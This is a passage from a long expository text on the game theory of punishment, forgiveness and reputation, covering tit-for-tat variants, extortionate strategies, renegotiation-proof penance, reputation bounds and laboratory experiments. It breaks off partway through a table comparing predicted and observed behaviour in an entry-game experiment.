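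Win-stay, lose-shift punishes the victim along with the offender, and with these payoffs the offender still breaks even. An offender that discounts the future at all gains by defecting deliberately. A player that always defects against this strategy alternates between 5 and 1, so it averages 3, the same as a cooperator, while its victim averages 1/2. The strategy would deter defection only if cooperation were worth more. It does better than generous tit-for-tat against a player that never retaliates, because after one accidental defection it keeps defecting and earns 5 per round. For a punisher concerned with deterring offences, contrition seems better than win-stay, lose-shift.

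### Extortion and generosity

Forgiveness also affects how two players divide the gains from cooperation. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a class of strategies they called zero-determinant. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) explain in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a player using such a strategy can enforce a linear relationship between its own score and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

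An extortionate version guarantees its user a larger share of everything above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. For example, a player can make its long-run surplus over 1 three times its opponent's by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the other, and 0 after mutual defection. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It earns an average of 41/11 (about 3.73) per round, and the opponent earns 21/11 (about 1.91). Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one.

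The opponent still does best by cooperating, since constant defection would leave both players with only 1. An extortioner relies on a threat, like the punisher in the entry game, but it also sometimes defects against an opponent that has done nothing wrong. Its policy fails against another extortioner. Each would have to earn three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both get 1.

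A generous version instead measures each player's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, and makes its user bear the larger share. Suppose a player always cooperates after the other has cooperated, and cooperates with probability 1/8 after being exploited and 1/4 after mutual defection. Its shortfall from 3 is then always twice its opponent's. Against a constant defector, it earns 7/9 while the defector earns 17/9, which is less than the 3 the defector would have earned by cooperating. Deterrence requires only that an offender do worse than it would have by cooperating, even if it still does better than the punisher.

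Knight and colleagues added strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament to Axelrod's original field. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first with an average score of 2.834, and Borufsen's program came second. Generous tit-for-tat with *q* = 0.33 was third with 2.819, and strict tit-for-tat was fourth with 2.812. Other zero-determinant strategies were scattered across the ranking. These differences are small, and the matches contained no mistakes, so the results mainly show that moderate forgiveness does little harm to a strategy's score in a cooperative field.

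Knight and colleagues also reran the original 63 programs with a 1 per cent error rate. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit-for-tat fell below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. But the winner cooperated less than average, in 61 per cent of rounds. This is a reason to be wary of unlimited generosity in a mixed field. It is little evidence about how forgiving strategies fare once everyone expects mistakes, since the entrants wrote their programs for a game without any.

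### What people do when moves can go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested forgiveness on 384 participants in a laboratory at Harvard. Each played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different partners. After every round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In the main version, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one.

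A player who cooperated always gave up 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. With a benefit of 3, even strict tit-for-tat could not have deterred defection. A deliberate defection saved 2 points. The chance of another round in which the partner could retaliate was 7/8, and because of errors, a partner who switched from cooperation to defection raised the chance of an actual defection by only 3/4. The expected loss from retaliation was therefore at most 3 × 7/8 × 3/4, or about 1.97 points. With a benefit of 8, the maximum expected loss was 5.25 points, so a partner using generous tit-for-tat could have forgiven up to about 62 per cent of defections and still deterred them.

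Players responded to these incentives. In the last four games of each session, they cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when the benefit was 3, and in 49, 61 and 59 per cent when it was 4, 5 and 8. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which means not punishing a first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after having punished. By this definition, players forgave in 15 and 18 per cent of opportunities when the benefit was 3 and 4, and in 33 and 32 per cent when it was 5 and 8.

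To isolate the effect of mistakes, they also ran the game with a benefit of 8 at lower error rates:

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency after a first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were thus more patient with a defection if it might have been an accident, and many gave this reason in a questionnaire afterwards. They cooperated about as much with a few errors as with none. (GPT-4 also began cooperating again after a defection when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, according to *Playing repeated games with large language models*.)

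Few players used strict tit-for-tat, and Fudenberg and colleagues found no evidence that anybody used win-stay, lose-shift, even when the benefit was 8 and that strategy was an equilibrium. Many players waited for two or three defections before reacting. With a benefit of 8, an estimated 20 per cent used tit-for-two-tats, which punishes only after two defections in a row, and 23 per cent always defected. With a benefit of 4, the most common strategies were lenient but unforgiving. An estimated 46 per cent of players tolerated one or two bad rounds and then never cooperated again.

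In this experiment, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation could be an equilibrium, and the successful cooperative strategies were lenient. But a player that defects every other round can exploit tit-for-two-tats. With Axelrod's payoffs, such a player would average 4 points a round, more than it could get by cooperating. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for this strategy but did not detect it. Their games lasted about eight rounds on average, which gave players little time to learn how much defection a lenient partner would tolerate, so a punisher may not see the same restraint from a long-standing opponent.

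Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, also found in experiments that mistakes reduced people's cooperation with a partner who followed strict tit-for-tat, and recommend generosity as a remedy. Klapwijk and Van Lange, in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, suggest that generosity works because it communicates trust. If so, generosity is more valuable than the calculation of the limit implies, because that calculation counts only the feuds that generosity prevents.

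### Punishing hard, but only once

Letting a share of offences go unpunished is one form of forgiveness. Another is to punish every offence and forgive immediately afterwards. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, find that the second policy is often best in a group that has a specialized enforcer, such as a police force. In their model, producers choose how much effort to contribute to the common good, and the enforcer then chooses how much to spend on punishing each of them. Spending *y* on punishing a producer reduces the enforcer's payoff by *y* and the producer's by *g*(*y*).

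The enforcer would rather save its money, so the group needs a way to make it punish offenders. In the equilibrium with the most cooperation, the enforcer punishes an offender as harshly as it is willing to, and everybody then goes back to cooperating. If it fails to punish, all cooperation ends. The enforcer benefits from the producers' cooperation, so it will carry out any punishment that costs it no more than the future cooperation is worth to it. For example, if cooperation is worth 1 per round to the enforcer and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the later rounds are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so it will spend up to 9 on a single punishment.

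In the basic model, the producers can't withdraw their cooperation from an offender without also hurting the enforcer. If they suspended cooperation for one round after each offence, the later rounds would be worth only 8.1 to the enforcer, so it would spend at most that much on punishment. An offender that benefits from cooperation as much as the enforcer does would lose 0.9 through the suspension, but would face 0.9 less enforcement spending. If each unit of spending does the offender exactly 1 unit of harm, the suspension has no effect on deterrence, and if it does more harm than that, the suspension weakens deterrence. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in both cases one-time punishment is optimal among all possible equilibria of the model. If enforcement is less effective, the best equilibrium combines it with a round in which the offender keeps up its effort while the others reduce theirs.

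Spreading the punishment over several rounds would also weaken it. Suppose the enforcer will spend at most 9 in any round. If it imposes each punishment in a single round, a producer that never contributes faces the full 9 from the first round. If it spreads each punishment over three rounds, the same producer faces 3 in the first, 6 in the second and 9 only from the third. An offender that expects further punishment whatever it does is also less willing to start contributing again.

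This result doesn't contradict the case for generous tit-for-tat, because the main model has no accidents and everyone sees every act. A harsh punishment that deters all offences then does no harm, since nobody has to impose it. If producers sometimes failed by mistake, the enforcer would have to punish people who had meant no harm, and a milder penalty might be better. One-time punishment does, however, limit how far the effects of an accident spread. Where a group relies on withdrawing cooperation, one mistake can start a general collapse, as small transgressions have started feuds in societies with weak states. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if both a producer and the enforcer err. If each erred 1 per cent of the time, independently, that would happen once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100.

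### When both sides would rather cancel the punishment

The enforcer punishes because it fears that cooperation will otherwise collapse, but if it ever failed to punish, everyone would gain by ignoring the lapse and continuing to cooperate. The threat of permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. After an offence, carrying out the threat gives each player 1 per round when both could have 3. If they can talk, they will want to call the punishment off. A player that expects this will defect, collect 5, and return to 3 in the next round. If a pardon is certain, *q* in the earlier formula is 1 and every offence gains 2.

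The main objection to forgiveness is that a punisher that decides after each offence whether a pardon would leave both sides better off will always find that it would, and will deter nothing. This is true even if the original threat was subgame perfect. A punisher that forgives a third of offences under a fixed policy can still deter them. In the usual proofs, a player punishes an offender only because the offender would otherwise punish it for failing to do so, and both could often agree to drop the whole arrangement. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) addresses this weakness.

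Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin therefore proposed a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the situations that can arise under it leaves both players worse off than another. Permanent defection fails because each player gets 1 after an offence but got 3 before it. Tit-for-tat also fails if the players are patient, since both lose when they take turns defecting.

A punishment can be credible if the punisher gains from carrying it out. Suppose that an offender must do a penance by cooperating for one round while the punisher defects, after which both return to cooperation. If the offender defects during the penance, the penance starts again. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, uninterrupted cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each player. At the start of a penance, the offender can expect 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 and the punisher 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. The punisher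 would get only 30 by granting a pardon, so it refuses.

The offender has reason to accept the penance, because refusing for one round would bring it 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 instead of 27. The prospect of penance also deters the offence, because defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, less than the 30 from cooperating. One round of penance is enough if δ is at least 2/3. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.58, not much above the 1/2 that permanent defection requires. Penance therefore removes the temptation to pardon while giving up little deterrence.

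The offender might still try to pay the punisher to skip the penance. In the example, the punisher would accept any compensation greater than 2, the difference between 32 and 30. An offender that paid only 2 would be left with 28, so the offence would be worth 5 + 0.9 × 28 = 30.2, slightly more than cooperating. A penance of two rounds removes this incentive. It is worth 33.8 to the punisher, so the offender would have to pay at least 3.8 to avoid it, which would reduce the value of the offence to at most about 28.6.

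This penance is essentially the rule that contrite tit-for-tat follows after an accident. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, generalized van Damme's observations about the prisoner's dilemma to other repeated games in which players will not accept punishments that harm both of them. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that for almost all two-player games with finitely many moves, sufficiently patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium in which neither could do better without the other doing worse. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

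The weak test compares an equilibrium only with itself, so it admits some poor outcomes. Two players who always defect pass it, because their plan gives them the same payoff of 1 per round in every situation and so contains nothing better to switch to. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* notes that a stronger test, which also compares the equilibrium with others, can reject this outcome. How far players can renegotiate in practice depends on whether they can talk, who can make proposals and whether the other side will trust a new agreement after an offence.

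Penance also requires both sides to agree on who offended. If each believes the other defected first, each will wait for the other to cooperate, and the punisher's gain from the penance gives it a reason to insist that the other side is the offender. Forgiving at random avoids this dispute because it requires nothing of the offender. Some punishers also gain nothing from the punishment itself. In the entry game, a fight lowers the monopolist's payoff by 1 whatever the entrant does afterwards, so a monopolist that punishes only part of the time has to justify each fight by its effect on later challengers.

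## How often a punisher must punish to stay believed

In the entry game, a challenger with *b* = 1/2 stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not, so a punisher may not need to fight every entrant. The four views differ on how often it can fail to punish. The cases for binding and for looking committed both assume that the punisher punishes every offence, while the case for forgiveness assumes that others will put up with some lapses.

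### Fighting just over half the time

Suppose the punisher faces an endless series of challengers, one in ten of whom enters by mistake. If the threat of punishment deters the others, the punisher collects a payoff of 2 in nine out of ten rounds and has to respond to an entry in the other one.

| Policy | Cost of fights per round | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fights every entrant | 0.10 | 1.70 |
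| Fights just over half of them | about 0.05 | about 1.75 |
| Fights none, but challengers think it would | 0 | 1.80 |
| Fights none, and challengers know it | 0 | 0 |

Fighting just over half of the entrants deters as well as fighting all of them, and roughly halves the punisher's losses from fighting. The saving is small here because the punisher loses only 1 per fight. If it lost 10 per fight, it would save about 0.5 per round. The saving shrinks as the market becomes more tempting. With *b* = 0.9, the punisher has to fight more than nine entrants in ten, so it can avoid at most a tenth of the losses. The share of offences that a punisher can let pass depends on what the offender stands to gain, as does the limit on forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma.

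Fighting some entrants and letting others go unpunished deters challengers only if they can judge how often the punisher fights. They see it respond to about ten entries in 100 rounds. A punisher that fights 60 per cent of entrants at random has a 37 per cent chance of fighting five or fewer of the first ten, which looks too weak to deter anyone. After 100 entries, the chance of having fought half or fewer is only about 3 per cent, but 100 entries take about 1,000 rounds. The punisher could keep its record near 60 per cent by following a fixed schedule, but challengers who worked out the schedule would enter whenever the punisher was not due to fight.

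Partial punishment also fails if challengers treat a single lapse as proof of weakness, as they do in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium. A punisher that fights half of its entrants will, on average, first give way at the second entry, or after about 20 rounds. If all later challengers then enter and it gives way to them, it earns 0 from then on. With δ = 0.9, the later rounds are worth 0.9 × 1.7/(1 − 0.9) = 15.3 to a punisher that always fights, so the first lapse saves 1 but loses 15.3.

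In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single failure to fight proves that the punisher is not committed, because the only commitment type always fights. If challengers also consider a type that fights 60 per cent of the time, one failure is only weak evidence against commitment, and they have to track how often the punisher fights.

### At most six rounds of doubt

A punisher that always follows through doesn't need challengers to keep an accurate count of how often it punishes. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows that if challengers give any positive probability to a type that always plays the Stackelberg strategy, an ordinary player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound. This bound approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient.

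The proof counts the rounds in which challengers can doubt the threat. Suppose that the prior probability of the commitment type is 0.01, that *b* = 1/2, and that the punisher fights every entrant. A challenger enters only if it thinks the probability of a fight is 1/2 or less. The punisher's reputation is the probability that challengers assign to the commitment type. By Bayes' rule, a fight divides this reputation by the probability of a fight that the challenger had expected, so each fight against a doubting challenger at least doubles it. Six such fights raise it from 0.01 to at least 0.64, after which challengers expect a fight and stay out. The punisher therefore faces at most six challengers who doubt the threat, however long the game lasts.

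Milgrom and Roberts used similar arithmetic to limit the number of entries in their model, but Levine and Fudenberg's bound applies to every equilibrium. In the entry game without mistakes, the worst that can happen is that all six doubting challengers come first. The punisher then loses 1 in each of the first six rounds and earns 2 in every later one. If later rounds count for less according to δ, its average payoff per round is

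−(1 − δ⁶) + 2δ⁶ = 3δ⁶ − 1.

The bound is about 0.59 when δ is 0.9, 1.82 when δ is 0.99, and 1.98 when δ is 0.999. Always following through is therefore a safe policy for a patient punisher. It need not be the best one, because the bound only guarantees that the punisher's equilibrium strategy, whatever it is, earns at least this much.

Levine and Fudenberg's result needs adjusting for games in which players move in turn, because observers may be unable to tell two strategies apart. Mailath and Samuelson give the example of a customer who finds out whether a firm makes an effort only if she buys from it. A customer who doubts the firm doesn't buy, so the firm can't prove her wrong, and it may earn nothing even if customers think it might be committed to making an effort. Players also move in turn in the entry game, but there a challenger that doubts the threat enters, which gives the punisher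 a chance to fight.

Mailath and Samuelson also give a more general version of the count, which shows how much longer a partial punisher takes to convince anyone. They measure a challenger's error in a round by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of what happens to the probability the challenger gave it. If the punisher always fights and the challenger expects a fight with probability 1/2, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. The expected errors over the whole game add up to at most −ln *p*, where *p* is the prior probability of the type that the punisher imitates. With *p* = 0.01, this limit is about 4.6, so there can again be at most six rounds of doubt (4.6/0.69 ≈ 6.6).

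Now suppose that the punisher imitates a type that fights two times in three, which also has a prior probability of 0.01. A challenger that expects a fight half the time is nearly right, so its error is only

(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) ≈ 0.06.

The same total of 4.6 now allows up to 81 rounds of doubt on average. If a tenth of challengers enter by mistake, this punisher, once believed, would save about 0.03 per round compared with one that always fights. In the worst case for each policy, these savings would take more than 5,000 rounds to make up for the extra rounds of doubt. This is a strong argument for following through while a punisher is still building its reputation.

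Errors in what observers see also make a full punisher take longer to be believed, in the same way. If the punisher fights every time but each report of its response has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, a doubting challenger again makes an error of only about 0.06. With a prior of 0.01, the punisher could face 81 rounds of doubt.

### What patient punishers do once challengers believe them

Punishers with the same guaranteed payoff can behave differently. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* gives the range of behaviour when the punisher is either ordinary or a commitment type that always plays the Stackelberg action. A very patient ordinary punisher can play that action with any frequency between a minimum and 1, depending on the equilibrium.

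In the paper's version of the entry game, the incumbent chooses between fighting and accommodating at the same moment as the challenger decides whether to enter, so fighting means setting low prices even if nobody comes. Let *k* be the share of its monopoly profit that it loses by doing this when the challenger stays out. The minimum frequency of fighting is then

(1 − *k*)*b* / (1 − *kb*).

With *b* = 1/2 and *k* = 1/2, this minimum is 1/3. The incumbent could reach it with two kinds of round. In two-thirds of rounds it fights half the time, which is just enough to keep challengers out, and earns an average of 3/4 of its monopoly profit. In the remaining third it accommodates an entrant and earns nothing. Its overall average is 1/2, the same as it would earn by always fighting. If it fought less often, it would earn less than that and would do better to imitate the commitment type.

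As *k* approaches zero, the minimum approaches *b*, the fight probability that deters a challenger. This is the same limit as in the partial punishment example. The cost of fighting an actual entrant doesn't affect the minimum.

Even in these equilibria, a lapse reveals that the punisher is ordinary. But challengers may still stay out afterwards if they expect the punisher to fight often enough, as they can in an endless game without commitment types. The result therefore allows a patient punisher to lapse openly in some equilibria. In others, challengers may enter forever after a single lapse, so the punisher fights every time. The minimum is also an average over all the ways an equilibrium could play out, so a single punisher's record can fall below it without contradicting the theory.

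If a government pays firms to enter the market, entry becomes more tempting and *b* rises, so the incumbent has to fight more often. With *k* = 1/2, the minimum frequency of fighting rises from 33 per cent at *b* = 0.5 to 82 per cent at *b* = 0.9 and 98 per cent at *b* = 0.99. But once the subsidy is large enough that a challenger gains by entering even if the incumbent fights, the incumbent stops fighting altogether.

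A commitment type is never tempted to lapse, which may be unrealistic. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, assumes instead that everyone knows the player would rather misbehave, but not how strongly. A buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If he does, the seller earns 1 by cutting quality or 1 − θ by making an effort, where θ is the cost of effort, known only to the seller. The buyer trusts the seller if he thinks the chance of effort is at least γ, which has the same role as *b* in the entry game. Pei's results extend to a class of games that includes entry deterrence, where cutting quality corresponds to leaving an offence unpunished.

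If sellers could commit, every seller would make an effort only with probability γ. With γ = 1/2 and θ = 0.4, this would earn 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 per round, compared with 0.6 for making an effort every time. If buyers know that θ is 0.4, a patient seller can earn at most 0.6 in equilibrium. But if buyers think the seller might be less tempted, with a θ of only 0.1, the highest equilibrium payoff rises to about 0.76, which is most of the gain that commitment would bring.

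To earn this much, the seller has to build a reputation, lose some of it by cutting quality, and then rebuild it. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, buyers keep trusting the seller while they slowly learn its type, and its reputation depends only on how often it has made an effort and how often it has cut quality. A high-cost seller always cuts quality when buyers are nearly certain that its cost is low. At other times it sometimes makes an effort and sometimes cuts quality. Even the lowest-cost type occasionally cuts quality, so a lapse damages a reputation without destroying it. In every equilibrium that is best for the seller, any type whose cost lies between the lowest and highest possible makes an effort in a share γ of rounds in the long run.

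This is the best theoretical support for lapsing openly, and it applies to individual records as well as averages. But it describes only the equilibria that are best for the seller. In other equilibria, buyers never trust any type and every seller earns nothing.

### Observers with short memories

Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, finds that short memories need not favour lapses, even though observers soon forget them. Each consumer sees only how many times the seller made an effort in the last *K* rounds, not in what order, and doesn't know how long the game has lasted. The seller may be a commitment type that always makes an effort. Pei shows that a patient seller can secure approximately its commitment payoff by making an effort every time, even if *K* is 1.

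Consumers don't remember enough for the argument to rely on doubling a reputation. Pei assumes that effort costs the seller less when consumers trust it. If restoring a lost reputation is worthwhile while consumers distrust the seller, keeping a good one is even more worthwhile. So an ordinary seller that lapses from a clean record never returns to one, which means it lapses from a clean record at most once in the whole game. Consumers who see a clean record can therefore be nearly certain that the seller will make an effort. The entry game has the same structure if staying ready to fight costs a punisher something when nobody enters, but less than an actual fight does.

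Longer memories make periodic lapses possible. Suppose *K* is 20 and the seller lapses once every 20 rounds. A consumer who sees one lapse in the record knows that the seller is not the commitment type, but puts the chance of a lapse in the current round at only about 1/20. If she would accept that risk, she trusts the seller. A challenger with *b* = 0.9 would also stay out, because it accepts a chance of up to 1/10 that the punisher will give way. With a memory of three rounds, one lapse in three would imply a risk of about 1/3, and the same challenger would enter.

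Pei proves that when observers' memory length *K* is below a certain limit, a patient seller makes an effort in almost all rounds in every equilibrium. Short memories thus encourage the seller to follow through, because each lapse makes up a large part of what observers know. Observers with long memories who see only totals may tolerate an occasional open lapse. The comparison assumes that observers see what the seller does in every round, but a punisher whom nobody challenges may have no punishments for them to see.

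### Reputations that fade or have gaps

If observers see only noisy signals, a punisher can fail to punish and hope that they blame the noise. Mailath, Samuelson and Martin Cripps showed that reputations are temporary under such conditions. If the player is ordinary, meaning not committed to a particular action, observers eventually become certain of it. The result requires that any signal can follow any action, that enough signals reveal what the player is doing, and that the player would rather not take the committed action once observers respond to that action as the player wants.

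For example, suppose that reports of the punisher's responses are wrong one time in three and its reputation is 95 per cent. If challengers expected even an ordinary punisher to fight every time, they would dismiss every report of a surrender as a mistake. An ordinary punisher could then surrender without damaging its reputation, so it would sometimes do so, and challengers would have to allow for that. Suppose they think an ordinary punisher fights 80 per cent of the time. The probability of a report of surrender is then 1/3 if the punisher is committed and 0.4 if it is ordinary, so one report lowers the punisher's reputation only from 95 to about 94 per cent.

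If an ordinary punisher kept fighting 80 per cent of the time, its reputation would fall gradually, typically reaching 50 per cent after about 300 reported entries. Meanwhile, it would avoid the losses from one fight in five.

This is consistent with the guaranteed payoff, because the guarantee concerns the average over the whole game as seen from the beginning, and even a patient player gives little weight to the very distant future. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that could earn only 1 per round if customers knew it was ordinary. If customers suspect it may be committed to high effort, a sufficiently patient firm can expect an average of at least 1¾. Yet in one equilibrium the firm almost certainly ends up making low effort forever, and customers expect low effort.

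When monitoring is imperfect, a punisher can thus benefit from skipping some punishments unseen, as long as it doesn't need its reputation to last. In an old relationship, the punisher may already have used up the reputation that made its threats credible. This matters because, as Mailath and Samuelson point out, an analyst often doesn't know how old a relationship is, in which case its long-run state may be a better guide than its early rounds.

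A punisher may also be able to remove lapses from its record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a seller can cut quality and then erase the evidence at a low cost. Consumers see how many good acts the record contains, but not what was erased. A patient opportunist still builds a reputation, because a long good record is evidence of honesty. As the record grows, the seller's reputation rises, but it becomes less likely to supply high quality and has more incentive to erase bad acts, because another good act adds little to a long record and a visible lapse would destroy more. If threats work the same way, a long and spotless record of retaliation makes observers more confident in the punisher, though never certain, but also makes the punisher more likely to hide its next failure to retaliate.

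Observers may have other sources of information, such as leaks from inside a firm. Mailath and Samuelson consider news that arrives every round regardless of what the player does. In their example, observers require a probability of 1/2 before they respond as the player wants. If the news identifies the player's type correctly more than about 78 per cent of the time, the reputational guarantee is worthless. If the news is barely more accurate than a coin toss, the guarantee is almost as good as it would be without the news. Between these levels of accuracy, some of the guarantee can survive, because a committed act that observers did not expect can outweigh a long run of unfavourable news.

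Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, add public news about whether the incumbent is tough to the chain-store game with a known last round. Challengers enter when the incumbent's reputation for toughness is below a cut-off, which rises as the last round approaches. An ordinary incumbent always fights when its reputation is above the cut-off and sometimes fights when it is below. If the news is informative enough, a slight suspicion that the incumbent is tough no longer deters every early challenger, however long the series and even if the incumbent is very patient. Each fight does less for a reputation that the news may soon correct, so a punisher whose organization leaks information has more reason to give way openly.

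### A reputation for punishing the right people

So far we have assumed that observers know when an offence took place. But they may see only that the punisher fought, and have to guess whether anyone provoked the fight. A threat deters only if it is conditional, so the punisher needs a reputation for fighting when somebody attacks and holding back otherwise.

Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, model this problem. Each challenger either cooperates or attacks. The punisher receives a private signal of what happened, which is right with probability *p*, and then fights or lets the matter pass. Later challengers see whether it fought, but not the signal. The punisher's payoffs depend on the signal, with *x* and *y* between 0 and 1:

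| | No attack detected | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it pass | 1 | *y* |
| Fights | *x* | 0 |

Fighting always lowers the punisher's payoff in that round, by 1 − *x* if it has detected no attack and by *y* if it has. If *p* is high enough, its best commitment is to fight only when it detects an attack. This persuades challengers to cooperate and earns the punisher *p* on average, because it still fights after false alarms, which occur in a share 1 − *p* of rounds.

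Challengers who see the punisher fight half the time cannot tell from that alone whether it fights in response to attacks or at random. If it fights at random, they might as well attack. Earlier theorems on reputation with imperfect monitoring therefore guarantee the punisher almost nothing in this case. Luo and Wolitzky show that challengers can tell the two patterns apart by considering which would suit the punisher better.

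If *x* + *y* is less than 1, a fight lowers the punisher's payoff less after an attack than without one. So however many fights the punisher wants on its record, it does best to fight attackers. A reputation for fighting the right number of times is then equivalent to a reputation for fighting attackers, and a patient punisher can secure at least *p*, however small the prior probability that it is committed. With *p* = 0.95, *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 0.3, it can secure nearly 0.95 per round.

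If *x* + *y* is greater than 1, an ordinary punisher would rather fight when nobody has attacked than after an attack, perhaps because real attackers are stronger. With *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.7, fighting lowers its payoff by 0.4 without an attack and by 0.7 after one. Challengers who think the punisher is probably ordinary don't take its fights as evidence that it treats people who cooperate any better. They attack, and the punisher earns only about 0.72, close to the least it can guarantee itself.

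In the favourable case, the model supports following through on threats, but it also implies that fighting more often doesn't necessarily make a threat more credible. A government that retaliates against the wrong group suffers the losses of a fight without giving anyone a reason to comply. Luo and Wolitzky's result also requires that challengers don't assign too high a probability to the punisher being a type that fights at random. Otherwise, a committed punisher may find it hard to show that it isn't that type.

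A punisher in this model cannot easily hide a policy of never fighting, even though nobody else sees the attacks. With *p* = 0.95, a punisher that keeps its commitment should fight over a false alarm about once in 20 rounds, so its chance of going 100 rounds without a fight is only about 0.6 per cent. Observers who saw 100 peaceful rounds would have more reason to suspect that the punisher ignores its alarms than to credit successful deterrence. Occasional lapses are harder to detect because the total number of fights can stay close to what observers expect.

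### When giving way can end the game

A punisher that needs several fights to convince challengers also has to survive them. An entrant may drive the incumbent out of the market, and a successful attack on a currency may end the central bank's policy. If the punisher has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each fight, it has a 53 per cent chance of surviving six. If its chance in each fight is 50 per cent, its chance of surviving all six is less than 2 per cent. The guarantee for patient punishers can then fail, because even a very patient punisher is likely to be eliminated before it benefits from its reputation.

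In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Daniel Luo studies a chain-store game in which the incumbent's response to entry affects whether it survives. In each round it survives, the incumbent earns 2 if the challenger stays out, 1 if the incumbent accommodates an entrant and 0 if it fights. Suppose the incumbent has a 0.9 probability of surviving a round with no entry. If nobody ever entered, its expected total earnings would be 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

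Suppose next that the incumbent survives a fight only 5 per cent of the time and an accommodated entry 10 per cent. If a surviving fighter deters all later challengers, fighting is worth 0.05 × 18 = 0.9. If every later challenger enters after an accommodation, giving way is worth 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.11. The incumbent should therefore fight, even though this halves its chance of surviving the round. Giving way would be better only if it survived an accommodated entry more than about 47 per cent of the time.

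This comparison assumes that challengers react the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the incumbent, which game theorists call a Markov restriction. Under this assumption, Luo proves that if surrender is dangerous enough, there is only one equilibrium, in which the incumbent is ready to fight every time and no challenger enters. Fighting becomes more attractive to the incumbent because surrendering could end the game.

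Without this restriction, the punisher can earn almost nothing. Suppose that everyone expects an ordinary incumbent to accommodate the first entrant. If it accommodates and survives, challengers reward it by staying out from then on, even though they now know that it is ordinary. When the incumbent chooses whether to fight, this later reward gives it a reason to accommodate. But it will probably not survive the first round, so the reward is worth little when the game begins. Luo considers such equilibria pathological, because challengers change their behaviour without changing their beliefs. The equilibria nevertheless show that a reputation for following through is less secure when the game can end than when it cannot.

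Luo applies the same method to a government that threatens to punish people who take part in a failed revolt. A participant gains 1 if the revolt succeeds and loses *c* if it fails. The government survives unless the share of the population that revolts exceeds a threshold, which varies from round to round around an average μ. When the threshold is nearly always close to μ and people observe it almost exactly, the threat deters them only if μ is greater than 1/(1 + *c*).

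If the punishment that suits the government best is *c* = 1, the government must be able to survive a revolt by more than half the population. With *c* = 3, being able to survive a revolt by a quarter is enough. A government that can't survive a revolt of the required size almost certainly falls in the first round, even if it would have carried out its threat, because people expect it to be gone before it can punish anyone.

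## How people, animals and states respond to threats that are not carried out

Theorists disagree about how much a lapse damages a punisher's reputation, partly because they make different assumptions about observers. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, one surrender ends a reputation, while the buyers in Pei's model tolerate occasional lapses. Experimenters can test such assumptions by showing people a punisher's record and seeing whether they challenge the punisher.

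### Challengers in the laboratory

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had people play the entry game for money in a laboratory at Princeton. Each punisher faced four or eight challengers in a row and earned 300 points whenever one stayed out. If challenged, an ordinary punisher earned 160 points by giving way and 70 by fighting. One punisher in three was a commitment type, whose payoffs made fighting the better choice. Challengers knew this proportion and saw how the punisher had answered every earlier challenge. Punishers chose their response before they knew whether the challenger would enter, so the experiment recorded their planned response even when the challenger stayed out.

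A fight cost an ordinary punisher 90 points, and each challenger that stayed out gained it 140. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a challenger that is indifferent stays out just often enough for a fight to break even. Here that is 90/140, or 64 per cent of the time, so such challengers should enter 36 per cent of the time. The results were quite different:

| | Predicted with 4 challengers | Predicted with 8 challengers | Observed |
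|---|---|---|---|
| First challenger enters | 36% | Never | Over 80% with 4, and a large majority with 8 |
| Ordinary punisher fights the first challenger | Sometimes | Always | Less than half the time in both games |
| Ordinary punisher fights late challengers | Less and less often | Less and less often | Often, until the second-to-last round |

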